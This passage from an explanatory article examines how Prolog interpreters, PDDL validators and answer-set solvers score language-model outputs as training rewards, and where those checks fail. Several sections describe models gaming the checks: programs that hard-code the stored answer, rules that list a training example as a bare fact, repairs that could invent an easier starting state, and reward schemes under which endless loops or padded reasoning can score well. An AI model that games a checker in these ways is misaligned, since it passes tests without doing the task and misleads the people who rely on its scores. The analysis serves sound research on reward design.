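The order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference in logic, but with these two swapped, the Prolog query `can_eat(X)` now fails and no longer returns Tom. X has no value when Prolog reaches `\+ allergic(X)`, so Prolog checks whether anyone is allergic. It finds Maria, so the condition fails. *Negation as failure*, by Blackburn and colleagues, shows the same effect with a rule about which burgers someone enjoys.

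*"is-not-provable" vs. "is-not-true"*, from the Swedish institute SICS, gives two conditions under which Prolog's `\+` behaves like real negation. The program must contain complete information about the goal, so that true cases succeed and false ones fail in finite time, and the goal should contain no variables without values. Software can check for such variables automatically, but whether the program's information is complete depends on the situation it is meant to describe.

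### Where the search departs from logic

Rule order can decide whether Prolog answers at all. Here are the two `reach` rules again, with the rules in the opposite order and the two conditions of the recursive rule swapped:

```
reach(X, Y) :- reach(Z, Y), flight(X, Z).
reach(X, Y) :- flight(X, Y).
```

Their logical meaning is unchanged. But to prove `reach(vancouver, paris)`, Prolog must now prove `reach(Z, paris)`, which requires proving another goal of the same form, and so on until it runs out of memory. Blackburn and colleagues, in *Clause ordering, goal ordering, and termination*, made the same change to a program about family descent. The original program found that Rose is descended from Martha, but the altered version ended in an error message.

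Even well-ordered rules can loop. If the original flight program gains a return flight, `flight(toronto, vancouver).`, the query `reach(vancouver, toulouse)` makes Prolog alternate between Vancouver and Toronto forever. The program gives no way to reach Toulouse from Vancouver, but Prolog never reports this. Some systems offer tabling, which prevents many such loops by storing the results of goals so that Prolog need not pursue the same goal again. The programmer has to choose which rules to apply it to.

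A training script has to interrupt such programs. Pennino and colleagues give a reward of −0.1 when a program reaches their five-second limit without an answer, a much smaller penalty than for a wrong answer. A timeout doesn't distinguish an endless loop from a correct program that needs six seconds, and the slow program may finish in time on a faster machine. A timeout also provides no evidence that the query is false.

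Programmers can restrict the search themselves with the cut, written `!`. A cut always succeeds, and it commits Prolog to the rule it is using and to the choices it has made so far within that rule. Blackburn and colleagues' *The cut* uses a program for the larger of two numbers to show how this can go wrong:

```
max(X, Y, Y) :- X =< Y, !.
max(X, Y, X).
```

The first clause covers the case where Y is at least as large as X. The second is meant for all other cases, and the cut normally keeps Prolog from trying it when the first applies. The query `max(2, 3, M)` correctly returns 3. But the query `max(2, 3, 2)`, which asks whether 2 is the larger of 2 and 3, wrongly succeeds. The first clause requires its last two arguments to be equal. Since 3 and 2 are not, Prolog never reaches the cut and tries the second clause, which matches.

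Taken literally, that lower line means that the larger of any two numbers is the one given first, and Prolog derived exactly what the program states. A cut can only remove answers from a search, so it can't by itself make Prolog derive something that the clauses don't imply. But it can hide a false clause from most queries. The fault in `max` would never show up in a script that only queries for the value of M. Programmers call a cut "red" if removing it would change the program's meaning and "green" if it only saves time. SICS's *The Cut* describes red cuts as destroying the logic.

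Prolog's unification takes a shortcut as well. Before giving a variable a value, a full unification algorithm checks whether the variable occurs inside that value, and fails if it does. Most Prolog systems leave out this "occurs check" by default. Suppose a program states that every number is less than its successor, with `s(X)` standing for the number after X:

```
less(X, s(X)).
```

The query `less(Y, Y)` tests whether some number is less than itself. It should fail, but in a Prolog system without the occurs check it succeeds, with Y equal to `s(Y)`, an infinite chain of successors. The system has derived a false conclusion from a true fact, so Prolog without the check is unsound, even though SLD-resolution is sound.

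SICS says it left out the check deliberately, because the check makes the time needed to match a variable grow with the size of the term instead of staying constant. It calls the inconvenience very slight and provides a separate command that performs the check. The omission should rarely matter for word problems about wages or pens, since the values are plain numbers with nothing nested inside them. It is a greater risk in programs that prove theorems or manipulate formulas.

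### Running a program and matching its answer

Researchers apply three checks of increasing strength to Prolog programs: whether the program runs, whether its answer equals a stored answer, and whether its rule entails every positive example and no negative one.

A run catches missing full stops, calls to predicates that don't exist, variables that never receive a value and, if there is a time limit, endless loops. It doesn't catch a wrong formula. Mellgren and colleagues used this kind of check to decide when to stop sampling in their "multiple-try" tests. The model could write up to 20 programs for a problem, and the script stopped at the first that returned any number. They compared that number with the stored answer only afterwards, so a program with a wrong result could end the sampling before the model had written a correct one.

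The answer match catches any error that changes the number. Here is a small problem to test it on. A shop has three boxes of four pens and gives away five pens. How many are left? The following program contains three candidate solutions:

```
boxes(3).
per_box(4).
given_away(5).
multiply(X) :- boxes(B), per_box(P), given_away(G), X is B*P - G.
add(X) :- boxes(B), per_box(P), X is B + P.
constant(7).
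```

All three return 7, which is the correct answer, so all three pass. Now let the shop have five boxes, which means changing the top line to `boxes(5).`

| Candidate | Calculation for three boxes | Three boxes | Five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `multiply` | 3 × 4 − 5 | 7 | 15 |
| `add` | 3 + 4 | 7 | 9 |
| `constant` | none | 7 | 7 |

With five boxes, 15 pens are left, and only `multiply` returns that number. The `add` rule adds boxes to pens and ignores the pens given away. The `constant` rule ignores the problem, as some trained models' programs do. Prolog made no error in any of the six runs. Each run certifies that the result follows from the program's facts and rules, and a match with the stored answer certifies only the final number.

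The match also depends on the stored answer being right. When Mellgren and colleagues ran reference programs for 7,473 GSM8K problems, 15 results disagreed with the dataset's answers. The dataset was wrong in 14 of those cases and the Prolog program in one. A correct program would have failed the match on those 14 problems.

Exact comparison can mark a correct program wrong even when the stored answer is correct. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, which does not equal a stored 0.3. Mellgren and colleagues avoided such rounding by running the reference programs with a Prolog library that calculates with exact fractions.

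### Checking a rule against examples

Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, built a system that applies the strongest of the three checks. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks the model for a Prolog rule that separates them. For the easiest tasks, a suitable rule might be:

```
eastbound(Train) :- has_car(Train, Car), car_len(Car, long).
```

The system combines the model's rule H with the background facts B about the trains and runs the result in Prolog. The rule passes if

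$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for all } e \in E^+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for all } e \in E^-$$

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", E⁺ is the set of positive examples (the eastbound trains), and E⁻ is the set of negative examples. Without the negative examples, a rule that classified every train as eastbound would pass.

Here, a statement is entailed if Prolog can derive it under the closed-world assumption. The assumption is justified because the same system generated the trains and listed all their cars. A rule such as "the train has no red car" is therefore safe, provided that the variable for the train has a value before Prolog evaluates the negation.

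This check catches rules that are too broad, because they include a westbound train, and rules that are too narrow, because they miss an eastbound one. The rule's wording doesn't matter, so a model can pass with a rule that looks nothing like the one that generated the task. Helff and colleagues also calculate a partial score, the fraction of trains that the rule classifies correctly. Their tasks contain equally many eastbound and westbound trains, so a rule that classifies all of them as eastbound, or none of them, scores 0.5 without distinguishing between the two.

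Helff and colleagues' tests of language models show that rules that run can still fail their tasks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote syntactically valid rules on every task, but its rules passed on 93% of tasks in the easiest of four tiers and on none in the hardest. OpenAI's o3, a later model trained to reason at length, wrote valid rules on only 80% of tasks but passed on 45% of those in the hardest tier. A reward based only on valid syntax would have scored GPT-4o higher than o3.

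A rule that classifies every listed train correctly can still misclassify a new one. The simplest tasks have only one eastbound and one westbound train, identical except for the feature that matters. If that feature is a long car and all the cars are red, "has a long red car" also passes, although it would misclassify a train whose only long car is blue. The bare fact `eastbound(train0).` also passes if train0 is the only eastbound train, and some models exploit example-based checks in this way. The hardest tasks have 32 trains, which excludes many more accidental rules, but not all of them.

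The pens problem allows a more exact account of such accidents. With B boxes, P pens in each and G given away, `add` agrees with `multiply` if BP − G = B + P, which is the same as

$$G = (B - 1)(P - 1) - 1$$

For three boxes of four pens, the right-hand side is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, the number given away in the original problem. For five boxes it is 11. If a tester had changed the problem to five boxes and eleven pens given away, both rules would have returned 9, and `add` would have passed again. Changing only the number of boxes also can't expose a program that reads that number correctly but has the 4 and the 5 written into its formula. A tester therefore has to vary all three numbers more than once.

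Such a test has to run the same program on each set of numbers. Pennino and colleagues also evaluated their models on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of grade-school problems with altered names and numbers, but the model writes a new program for each version. The results therefore measure how reliably the model translates problems of a given kind, not whether any one of its programs would work with different numbers.

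## Does passing the check mean the original problem was solved?

An output can pass the check without solving the original problem if the formal description is wrong, as when the driving example left out fuel. The risk depends partly on who writes the description.

### Who writes the formal description?

In many planning benchmarks, people wrote the PDDL files in advance. The model sees a description in words and the names of the actions, but not the files. Huang and Zhang used such benchmarks to test models that write PDDL. Each model turned the description into a domain file and a problem file, a planner searched for a plan that fitted them, and VAL checked that plan against the benchmark's files. On 100 blocks-world tasks, the planner found a plan for GPT-4o's files in 64 cases, and 60 of those plans were also valid under the benchmark's files. The other four solved only the problem that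 GPT-4o had written down.

A program can also write the description. Helff and colleagues generate their train puzzles this way, so the labels always agree with the facts.

Other systems have the model write the whole description and check the plan only against that description. A pass then means very little, because the planner and VAL read the same files, and a sound planner returns only plans that are valid for those files. Prolog studies usually have a stored answer to compare with the result, but a new planning task usually has none.

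### How a missing precondition makes an impossible plan valid

Consider again the task of reversing a red block that sits on a blue one. Suppose that a model writing the domain file leaves `(clear ?x)` out of the preconditions of `pick-up`. The robot can now take the blue block out from under the red one:

| Action | Facts after the action |
|---|---|
| (start) | on red blue, ontable blue, clear red, handempty |
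| pick-up blue | on red blue, clear red, holding blue |
| stack blue red | on red blue, on blue red, clear blue, handempty |

Each block now sits on the other, which is physically impossible. But the goal `on blue red` is true and both actions met their preconditions, so VAL passes the plan. A planner that looks for the shortest plan would return this two-action plan, since the shortest correct plan has four actions.

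Tests on problems known to be solvable can reveal rules that are too strict, but not rules that are too loose. Removing a precondition never makes a valid plan invalid, because every action that was allowed before is still allowed, so all the test problems can still be solved with the faulty file. Leaving out a fact that an action should add, however, can make a correct plan fail. If `put-down` did not restore `handempty`, for example, the robot could not pick up the blue block after putting the red one on the table.

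### LAPI(S)2: valid plans that the true domain rejects

Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, in *LAPI(S)2*, measured how often plans that pass a model's own files also work under the true ones. In their system, demonstrated at the automated planning conference ICAPS 2026, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a domain file from a description in words, then a problem file that must use the same types and predicates. The system also checks for flaws such as a precondition that no action can make true. A planner produces a plan, VAL checks it, and any errors go back to the model for another attempt. The prompts forbid the model to change the initial state during these repairs, because it could otherwise remove an error by inventing an easier starting position.

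The last step runs the plan in a simulator that uses the true domain. The model may have used different names for actions and objects, so a language model first translates them into the true domain's names.

The test covered seven domains from the International Planning Competition, with 20 problems in each. All 140 plans passed when VAL checked them against the files the model had written, but only 73% ran successfully in the simulator. The success rate was 90% each in Blocksworld, Barman and Grippers, 85% in Termes, 75% in Floortile, 45% in Tyreworld and 35% in Storage.

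Musumeci and colleagues attribute the failures to mismatches in meaning that a symbolic validator cannot catch, but they do not break the failures down by cause. A missing precondition or a wrong fact in the initial state could cause such a failure. Translating names could also have spoiled some good plans, so the missing 27 points may not all be due to bad domain files.

In another respect, 73% is generous, because the system reached it by sending the simulator's error messages back to the model. A developer could not do this for a task without a true domain. The paper reports that every approach without this feedback scored 0%, including LLM+P, an earlier system that receives the true domain file and asks the model only for the problem file. Plans made from the true domain should often run in it, so LLM+P's zero is surprising, and the paper does not explain it. Unmatched names could be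 one cause. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about how well the other systems plan.

### Comparing generated files with a reference

Planetarium, a benchmark that Zuo and colleagues published in 2024, compares problem files instead of plans. It turns each file into a graph of objects and facts, adds goal facts that the file leaves implicit, and tests whether the generated file's graph matches the reference file's. Two files can match even if they name the objects differently. Musumeci and colleagues cite its early result that 96% of the generated files were valid PDDL but only 25% had the right meaning.

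Newer models do much better on Planetarium. Rosa, Santos and colleagues, in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave models a correct domain file and asked only for the problem file, with up to three attempts. They accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain and had a plan that VAL passed, and if a language model acting as a critic judged it faithful to the description. Afterwards they compared the files with references. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt, on about 60 tasks per row:

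| Tasks | Model | Accepted | Same meaning | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | 27% | 20% |
| Planetarium | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93% | 81% |
| Planetarium | Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 77% |
| Time and quantities | GPT-4.1-mini | 50% | no test | 0% |
| Time and quantities | GPT-5.5 | 98% | no test | 7% |
| Time and quantities | Opus 4.7 | 93% | no test | 25% |

"Same structure" means that the objects, initial facts, goal and any quantity to be minimized are identical after the objects are renamed to match. This is stricter than having the same meaning. All of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files had the right meaning, but 23% failed the structural comparison. The low figures for tasks with time and quantities therefore do not show that most of those files were wrong. Planetarium's test of meaning does not cover such tasks, so the number of correct files cannot be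 determined from these results.

Some structural mismatches are probably differences of convention. On three other classical domains, adding one worked example to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's rate of structural matches from 67% to 98%. Other mismatches are real errors. One task description asked for a rover to collect a soil sample and recharge as few times as possible. GPT-4.1-mini's file left out the request to minimize recharging but still passed every check, including the critic's.

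### Self-CriTeach: a model writes the rules for its own reward

A mistake in a domain file can affect every training reward that depends on the file. In *Self-CriTeach* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a four-billion-parameter language model wrote PDDL domains for robot tasks, which were then used to train the same model. A planner solved problems sampled from the domains, and the model turned the solutions into written reasoning. This produced 5,807 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

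Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward at every step of a plan. If X_t is the set of facts true at step t, the reward is the fraction of goal facts already achieved:

$$R_t = \frac{|X^{goal} \cap X_t|}{|X^{goal}|}$$

A separate penalty applies when an action's preconditions are false or the next state is inconsistent with the domain. Both the reward and the penalty depend on rules the model wrote.

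To guard against bad rules, Huang, Li and colleagues ran a planner on sampled problems and sent its error messages back to the model. They then removed predicates and actions that the planner did not need. Both steps test whether the domain allows enough for the planner to find a plan, so a domain with a missing precondition can pass. Removing a predicate may loosen the rules if the preconditions that mention it are also removed. They also describe checking plans in a physical simulation, but report no comparison between the generated domains and a reference.

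The one generated domain the paper prints has a fault of this kind. Its `stack` action requires both the held block and the block below to be marked `top`, meaning nothing is on them. But its `pick-up` action leaves the held block marked `top`, and no rule requires the two blocks to be different. The robot can therefore pick up a block and stack it on itself. In the standard blocks world, `pick-up` deletes `clear` for the held block, which prevents this. A planner has little reason to use this action, but a model that wrote it during training would break no precondition.

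Training raised the model's success rate from 26% to 46% on 1,400 test tasks, including three kinds of task it had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 43%, and the reward added about three points more. These scores come from simulating plans symbolically, so a fault shared by the training and test domains would not lower them.

Trials on a real robot arm, which attempted two tasks ten times each, provide some outside evidence. With accurate object positions, the trained model succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and a conventional planner in 14. When a vision model estimated the starting facts, the trained model succeeded in 13 and the planner in 6. The plans can evidently work on a physical robot, but two tasks are too few to show how often the generated rules are wrong.

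### Rewards from BDDL specifications

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, trained a model to plan household tasks with rewards from BDDL, the Behavior Domain Definition Language. A BDDL specification lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal, much like a PDDL problem file. The actions come from a separate library. A program simulates the plan, and if an action's precondition is false, it records an error and carries on. With g as the fraction of goal facts true at the end, the main part of the reward is

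$$R = (-0.5 + 2.5g) - \mathbf{1}[\text{any error}] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[g = 1]$$

Each **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A complete, error-free plan scores 2.5. A complete plan with an illegal action scores 1.5, the same as an error-free plan that achieves 80% of the goal.

Shi and colleagues also built specifications from video. One program identified the objects and their starting positions, and the written instruction supplied the goal. They tested this on 50 videos of tasks that already had official specifications. The simulator could load all 50 drafts, but a language model checking them for errors accepted only 37. Another language model judged 36 to be at least partly equivalent to the official versions.

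None of these video-based specifications appears in the paper's breakdown of its training data. Of the 2,117 training specifications, 959 were official and 1,158 were variants in which GPT-4o had changed the objects or their placement. The researchers checked that the variants were consistent with the available tools and discarded invalid ones. On held-out tasks, the model's rate of complete, error-free plans rose from 77.3% to 97.3%. Supervised training on plans that had passed the simulator accounted for 15 of those 20 percentage points. This result supports using rewards based on official and altered specifications, but it does not test rewards based on video.

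The action library also limits what the score means. The researchers began with 14 actions and found that many goals contained facts that none of these actions could produce. A program proposed new actions to produce those facts, and a language model reviewed the proposals. One of the 20 additions is `repair`, which makes a broken object unbroken in one step. A plan can therefore be perfect under these rules and still leave out nearly everything a robot would have to do.

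Official specifications can be wrong too. In one task, the instruction is to hide three Easter eggs next to a single tree, but the official goal requires one to be next to a shrub, so a plan that followed the instruction would fail the official check. The specification built from video had all three eggs by the tree.

### Starting from the formal task

Much of this difficulty disappears if the formal task is written before its description. A generator can create a PDDL problem and then describe it in words using a fixed template. The verifier uses the original files, so nobody has to reconstruct them from the description. AutoPlanBench works this way. On its blocks-world, gripper and floor-tile tasks, 98% to 100% of the PDDL files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote matched the reference files in structure.

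A developer can also put the formal facts in the prompt. The test prompts in Self-CriTeach list the predicates, the actions, the initial state and the goal. A plan that is valid under those rules solves the problem as posed, even if the rules describe a real robot inaccurately.

The description still has to be faithful to the formal problem. Huang and Zhang compared descriptions that follow PDDL almost word for word with more natural ones. The natural versions leave out what a person would take for granted, such as the fact that a hand holding a block is no longer empty. People checked that the descriptions were correct, but the models still scored lower as the wording became more natural. If a description leaves out something nobody could guess, even a sensible plan can fail.

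Generated tasks also cover only a small part of what people ask for. When Huang, Mohan and colleagues added one-sentence constraints to blocks-world and house-navigation tasks, the performance of the four reasoning models they tested roughly halved. Rosa and colleagues note that even their hand-written descriptions stay close to the structure of PDDL and are less open-ended than the language users write. High scores on such tasks do not show that a model could formalize an ordinary person's request.

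### Testing and repairing a domain file

If a reference domain exists, a program can test a generated one by exchanging plans between them. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, did this for eight domains. For each test problem, a planner finds a set of plans P under the reference domain and a set P′ under the generated one. VAL then checks each set under the other domain, and the score is the average of the two pass rates:

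$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|\{p \in P : p \text{ valid in the generated domain}\}|}{|P|} + \frac{|\{p \in P' : p \text{ valid in the reference}\}|}{|P'|}\right)$$

In the example with the missing `(clear ?x)`, every reference plan is still valid in the generated domain, so the left-hand fraction is 1. If only three of ten plans from the generated domain are valid in the reference domain, the score is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. A domain can score above one half even if most of the plans it produces are impossible. A perfect score shows that the two domains agree on the plans tested, which came from five problems per domain, but it does not prove that they are equivalent.

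Oswald and colleagues also used reference material to repair domain files. One method runs known correct plans in the generated domain and sends VAL's errors back to the model. This can expose rules that are too strict, but it would not detect the missing `(clear ?x)`, because the correct plans all still pass. Another method uses landmarks, which here are sets of actions. Every correct plan must contain at least one action from each set. Every correct plan for reversing the blocks includes `unstack red blue`, but the impossible two-step plan does not, so a landmark test would expose the fault.

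Without feedback, GPT-5-mini produced a domain with a perfect score in 17 of 160 runs. Landmark feedback alone raised this to 35, and both kinds of feedback combined with a search over possible repairs gave 34. Even with feedback, nearly four in five runs did not produce a perfect domain. The landmarks and correct plans also came from the reference domain, which a developer facing a new task would not have.

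Without a reference, a language model or a person has to judge whether the file is faithful. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from their critic, GPT-4.1-mini, by hand and agreed with 13. Of the 12 files it had accepted, three were unfaithful, and of the 12 it had rejected, eight were faithful. In one case it reported a contradiction because a crate was both "clear" and resting on another crate, although both can be true at once. Repairs guided by such feedback can make a file worse. On three domains, they lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of structural matches from 67% to 57%.

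Human review is slow, but it is more practical for domain files than for problem files. The blocks-world domain has only four actions, and one domain file can supply the rules for thousands of problems. A reader who compares `pick-up` with `stack` in the Self-CriTeach domain can find the self-stacking fault in minutes. Problem files differ from task to task, so reviewers can usually check only a sample.

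## What do models learn when a Prolog interpreter supplies the reward?

Pennino and colleagues rewarded language models for writing Prolog programs whose output matched the stored answers to GSM8K problems. They trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model, with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training data consisted of word problems and final answers, with no Prolog solutions to imitate.

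The model had to write its reasoning in ordinary language, then a program, then a query, each in its own tags. The script ran the query but did not check whether the reasoning made sense.

Pennino and colleagues drew four outputs for each problem in GSM8K's test set. Their main measure, pass@4, is the fraction of problems for which at least one of the four returned the right number. Some prompts contained a worked example ("one-shot") and others did not ("zero-shot"). The smallest model solved nothing without an example and reached only 0.13 with one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.31 without an example, and the 3-billion model rose from 0.35 to 0.78. But with an example in its prompt, the 7-billion model fell from 0.814 to 0.672 over 1,500 training steps.

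*The Interpreter as Teacher*, a shorter account of the same work by Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues, includes some of the trained models' programs. One calculates how much feed is left for a flock's last meal. Twenty chickens get 3 cups each per day, and the first two meals used 15 and 25 cups, so 20 cups remain. But the program multiplied the daily total by 24, with a comment that a day has 24 hours, which gives 1,400 cups. Another program consists of the single fact `shoe_budget(104).`, with no calculation. Mellgren and colleagues penalized this kind of shortcut in one of their reward schemes.

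### Why an endless loop can score better than a wrong answer

Pennino and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for the right number, −1 for a wrong one, −0.5 for a malformed program and −0.1 for a timeout. They therefore penalized a timeout a tenth as much as a wrong answer.

Suppose a program that finishes has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

This is higher than −0.1 only if p is above 0.45. When p is below 0.45, an endless loop has a better expected score than a real attempt at the problem. When p is below 0.25, even a program that cannot run has a better expected score than a real attempt.

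GRPO can enlarge this effect because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four programs loops, the other three return wrong numbers, and all four get the same format score. The rewards are −0.1, −1, −1 and −1, so the looping program gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as a correct program would get in a group with three wrong ones. When no program in the group is correct, training can therefore reinforce a loop as strongly as it would a solution.

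Pennino and colleagues don't report how often their models' programs timed out, so there is no evidence that the models learned to write programs that loop. A designer could remove the incentive by giving every failure the same score, but then a group with no correct program would provide no correctness signal.

### Reasoning contraction

As the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell, its outputs shrank to an average of about 41 tokens, enough for the tags and a few lines of code but hardly any reasoning. Pennino and colleagues call this "reasoning contraction" and describe the outputs as short, memorized patterns. The drop in accuracy was larger on problems that need more steps. The one-shot score fell from 0.588 to 0.201 on the version of GSM-Symbolic that adds two clauses to each problem.

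One change to the training added a point, as much as a correct answer earns, for any output whose reasoning was between about 90 and 130 tokens long. The rule ignores what the reasoning contains, so padding would also qualify. With this reward, the one-shot score on GSM8K after 1,500 steps was 0.856 instead of 0.672. Removing the KL penalty as well raised the score to 0.893.

The KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, it is proportional to

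$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}$$

where π_θ(y|x) is the trained model's probability of writing y and π_ref(y|x) is the reference copy's. To see how it works, divide all outputs into two styles and suppose that training raises the probability of one style to 50%. If the reference copy used that style 40% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02. If it used the style only 1% of the time, the divergence is about 1.61, roughly 80 times as much. The penalty is therefore largest when a model has to learn something it almost never did before.

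Pennino and colleagues blame the contraction on this penalty, which they think held the model too close to its starting point to learn a very different kind of programming. Their results with Lisp, another language that is rare in training text, do not fit this explanation well. Removing the penalty made little difference in Lisp, and they suggest that the model had less to learn because it was already better at that language. But in their tests, the untrained model, given no example, scored lower in Lisp (0.572) than in Prolog (0.637).

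The penalty might have kept the model near its original 0.814, but it also doesn't explain the fall to 0.672. The reference copy has a penalty of zero, so a model that maximized average reward minus the penalty would earn at least as much reward as the reference copy. However, the total reward includes up to 1.625 points for format, so format marks may have risen while accuracy fell. The 3-billion-parameter model also improved greatly in the original setup, before either change.

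The experiments can't settle the question, because Pennino and colleagues removed the penalty only after adding the length reward and report no run with the penalty removed but no length reward. The length reward accounts for 0.184 of the 0.221 difference between the original and final training methods in the one-shot setting, but the two changes contributed about equally in the zero-shot setting.

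Other work suggests that the penalty often matters little. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it from GRPO changed average accuracy on five benchmarks from 53.4% to 54.0%. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) traces the penalty to training with learned reward models, which are trained on outputs from a reference model, and argues that training with checkable answers can do without the penalty. Dropping it also saves the memory needed for the reference copy.

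### Why pass@4 flatters reliability

A pass@4 of 0.893 doesn't mean that the model answers 89.3% of problems correctly. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of four succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^4$$

If all problems were equally hard, a model that was right on about 43% of single attempts would score 0.893 when only one of four attempts has to be right, and it would get all four right on only about 3% of problems. Real problems vary in difficulty, though. A model that always succeeded on some problems and always failed on the rest would have the same accuracy on one attempt as on four. The single-attempt accuracy behind the score could therefore be anywhere from about 43% to 89%.

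Pennino and colleagues also define a stricter measure, pass^4, which requires all four programs to be right. It fell during the 7-billion-parameter model's original training, so reliability declined along with the chance of at least one success (pass@4). For the improved model, their result tables give only pass@4.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, treats accuracy on one attempt as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of what the model can solve in k attempts. Training can raise single-attempt accuracy while lowering pass@k. The guide also recommends drawing more than k samples and calculating pass@k from all of them, because an estimate from exactly k samples is noisy.

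A user who gets four different numbers also has no stored answer to check them against. Running the programs in the interpreter rules out those that crash, but doesn't show whether the others are correct.

The choice of measure also affects the comparison with earlier work. Pennino and colleagues compare their 0.893 with 0.72 for a model that Yang and colleagues trained on Prolog examples, but Yang and colleagues report 70.2% for that model and scored one program per problem. A fairer comparison is with two larger, untrained models that Pennino and colleagues tested themselves. Without a worked example, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.839, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.873, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.882. Its lead over the Qwen model is about 12 of 1,319 problems, which could easily be chance, but matching a model more than four times as large is still a considerable result.

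### SLR: puzzles generated from a hidden rule

GSM8K has a fixed number of problems, whereas the SLR system by Helff and colleagues generates its train puzzles automatically. The generator starts with the solution, a hidden rule such as "the train has a long car". It then creates trains with random properties and runs the rule in Prolog to label each one eastbound or westbound, keeping a train only if the puzzle still needs one in that class. Once it has enough trains in both classes, it produces a prompt for the model and a program that can check any proposed rule.

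Helff and colleagues call that program the symbolic judge. It reports whether the rule is valid Prolog and whether it passes, and gives a partial score for classifying the trains. According to *ReaComp* (2026), each call to Prolog takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. That is fast enough to grade a model's answers, but too slow to try every possible rule on the harder puzzles.

The resulting collection, SLR-Bench, has about 19,000 puzzles in 20 levels. Later levels have more trains, more cars per train, more properties and longer rules. From level 6 onward, a language model writes about 30% of the hidden rules, which adds features such as arithmetic and recursion. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, performed before and after training.

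| Tier | Levels | Trains per puzzle | Conditions in hidden rule | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1–5 | 2–6 | 1–2 | 70% | 96% |
| Easy | 6–10 | 6–12 | 1–3 | 7% | 54% |
| Medium | 11–15 | 14–22 | 2–5 | 0% | 18% |
| Hard | 16–20 | 24–32 | 4–5 | 0% | 5% |

These gains came from supervised fine-tuning, in which Helff and colleagues trained the model to reproduce each puzzle's hidden rule. Prolog had labelled the trains when the puzzles were made, but the judge's scores did not affect the weight updates. The training set left out the hard tier because of memory limits, so the 5% on that tier came from puzzles larger than any in training.

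Training seems to have improved more than the model's consistency. In a separate test with repeated attempts, the trained model's score with one attempt at each puzzle was equivalent to solving 8.2 of the 20 levels. The untrained model scored 6.0 with eight attempts at each puzzle.

Helff and colleagues also conclude that training on the levels in order of difficulty helps, but their comparison gives little support for this. Ordered training scored 6.01 levels, random order 5.99 and reverse order 5.93. The largest difference amounts to four puzzles on a test set of 1,000.

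Helff and colleagues ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, with the judge supplying the reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that had solved no puzzles beforehand. Its share of valid rules rose from 54% to 97%, and after training it solved 84% of basic puzzles, 27% of easy ones and 2% of medium ones. They stopped the run at level 7 because the reward collapsed. They suggest the harder puzzles exceeded the small model's capacity, but a single run can't rule out a problem with the training settings.

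### Answer-set programming: checking one clue at a time

Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming*, used a solver for a language related to Prolog. An answer-set program describes a set of possible answers and then adds constraints that eliminate some of them. For a puzzle about who walks which dog at what time, it might contain these lines:

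```
1 { walks(P, D, T) : person(P), dog(D) } 1 :- time(T).
:- walks(anna, _, A), walks(eva, _, E), A <= E.
```

The first line assigns exactly one person and one dog to each time. The second line keeps only the answers in which Anna walks later than Eva. The order of the lines doesn't affect the meaning, and adding a constraint can only reduce the set of answers. A script can therefore check an unfinished program after each clue. If the known solution is no longer among the answers, the model has made a mistake.

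Schrader and colleagues used this check to build training data from 50 puzzles. A model wrote five translations of each clue. A translation passed if the solver ran the program without errors or warnings and the program did not rule out the known solution. They kept only the clues that had both passing and failing translations, then fine-tuned models on the passing ones. Llama-3.3 70B produced 1,546 training examples this way.

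The solver also scored translations when the trained models were working on new puzzles, for which the script had no known solution. If the program so far had M answers, the score was 1/M, minus 1 for each of three faults: an error or warning, no answers, or too many answers. The script kept the translation with the highest score. If all the scores were negative, it asked for more translations or went back to an earlier clue. Schrader and colleagues call this score a reward, but the script used it only to choose among outputs, not to update the models' weights. They leave reinforcement learning with solver feedback to future work.

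The two checks miss opposite mistakes. The training filter accepts a constraint that eliminates nothing, such as a ban on walks after midnight when every walk is in the morning, because the true solution survives. When the solver ranks translations, a wrong constraint that leaves a single incorrect answer gets the top score of 1.

On 74 test puzzles, fine-tuning raised the share of puzzles Llama-3.3 70B solved from 31% to 55%, and adding selection by the solver raised it to 67%. Without fine-tuning, selection raised GPT-4.1-mini from 39% to 55%. Llama-3.1 8B solved none of the puzzles before fine-tuning, 22% after it, and 47% with selection as well. It learned from the larger model's examples and a separate set of simple answer-set statements because its own attempts were too poor to use.

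### How much of the improvement is just valid code?

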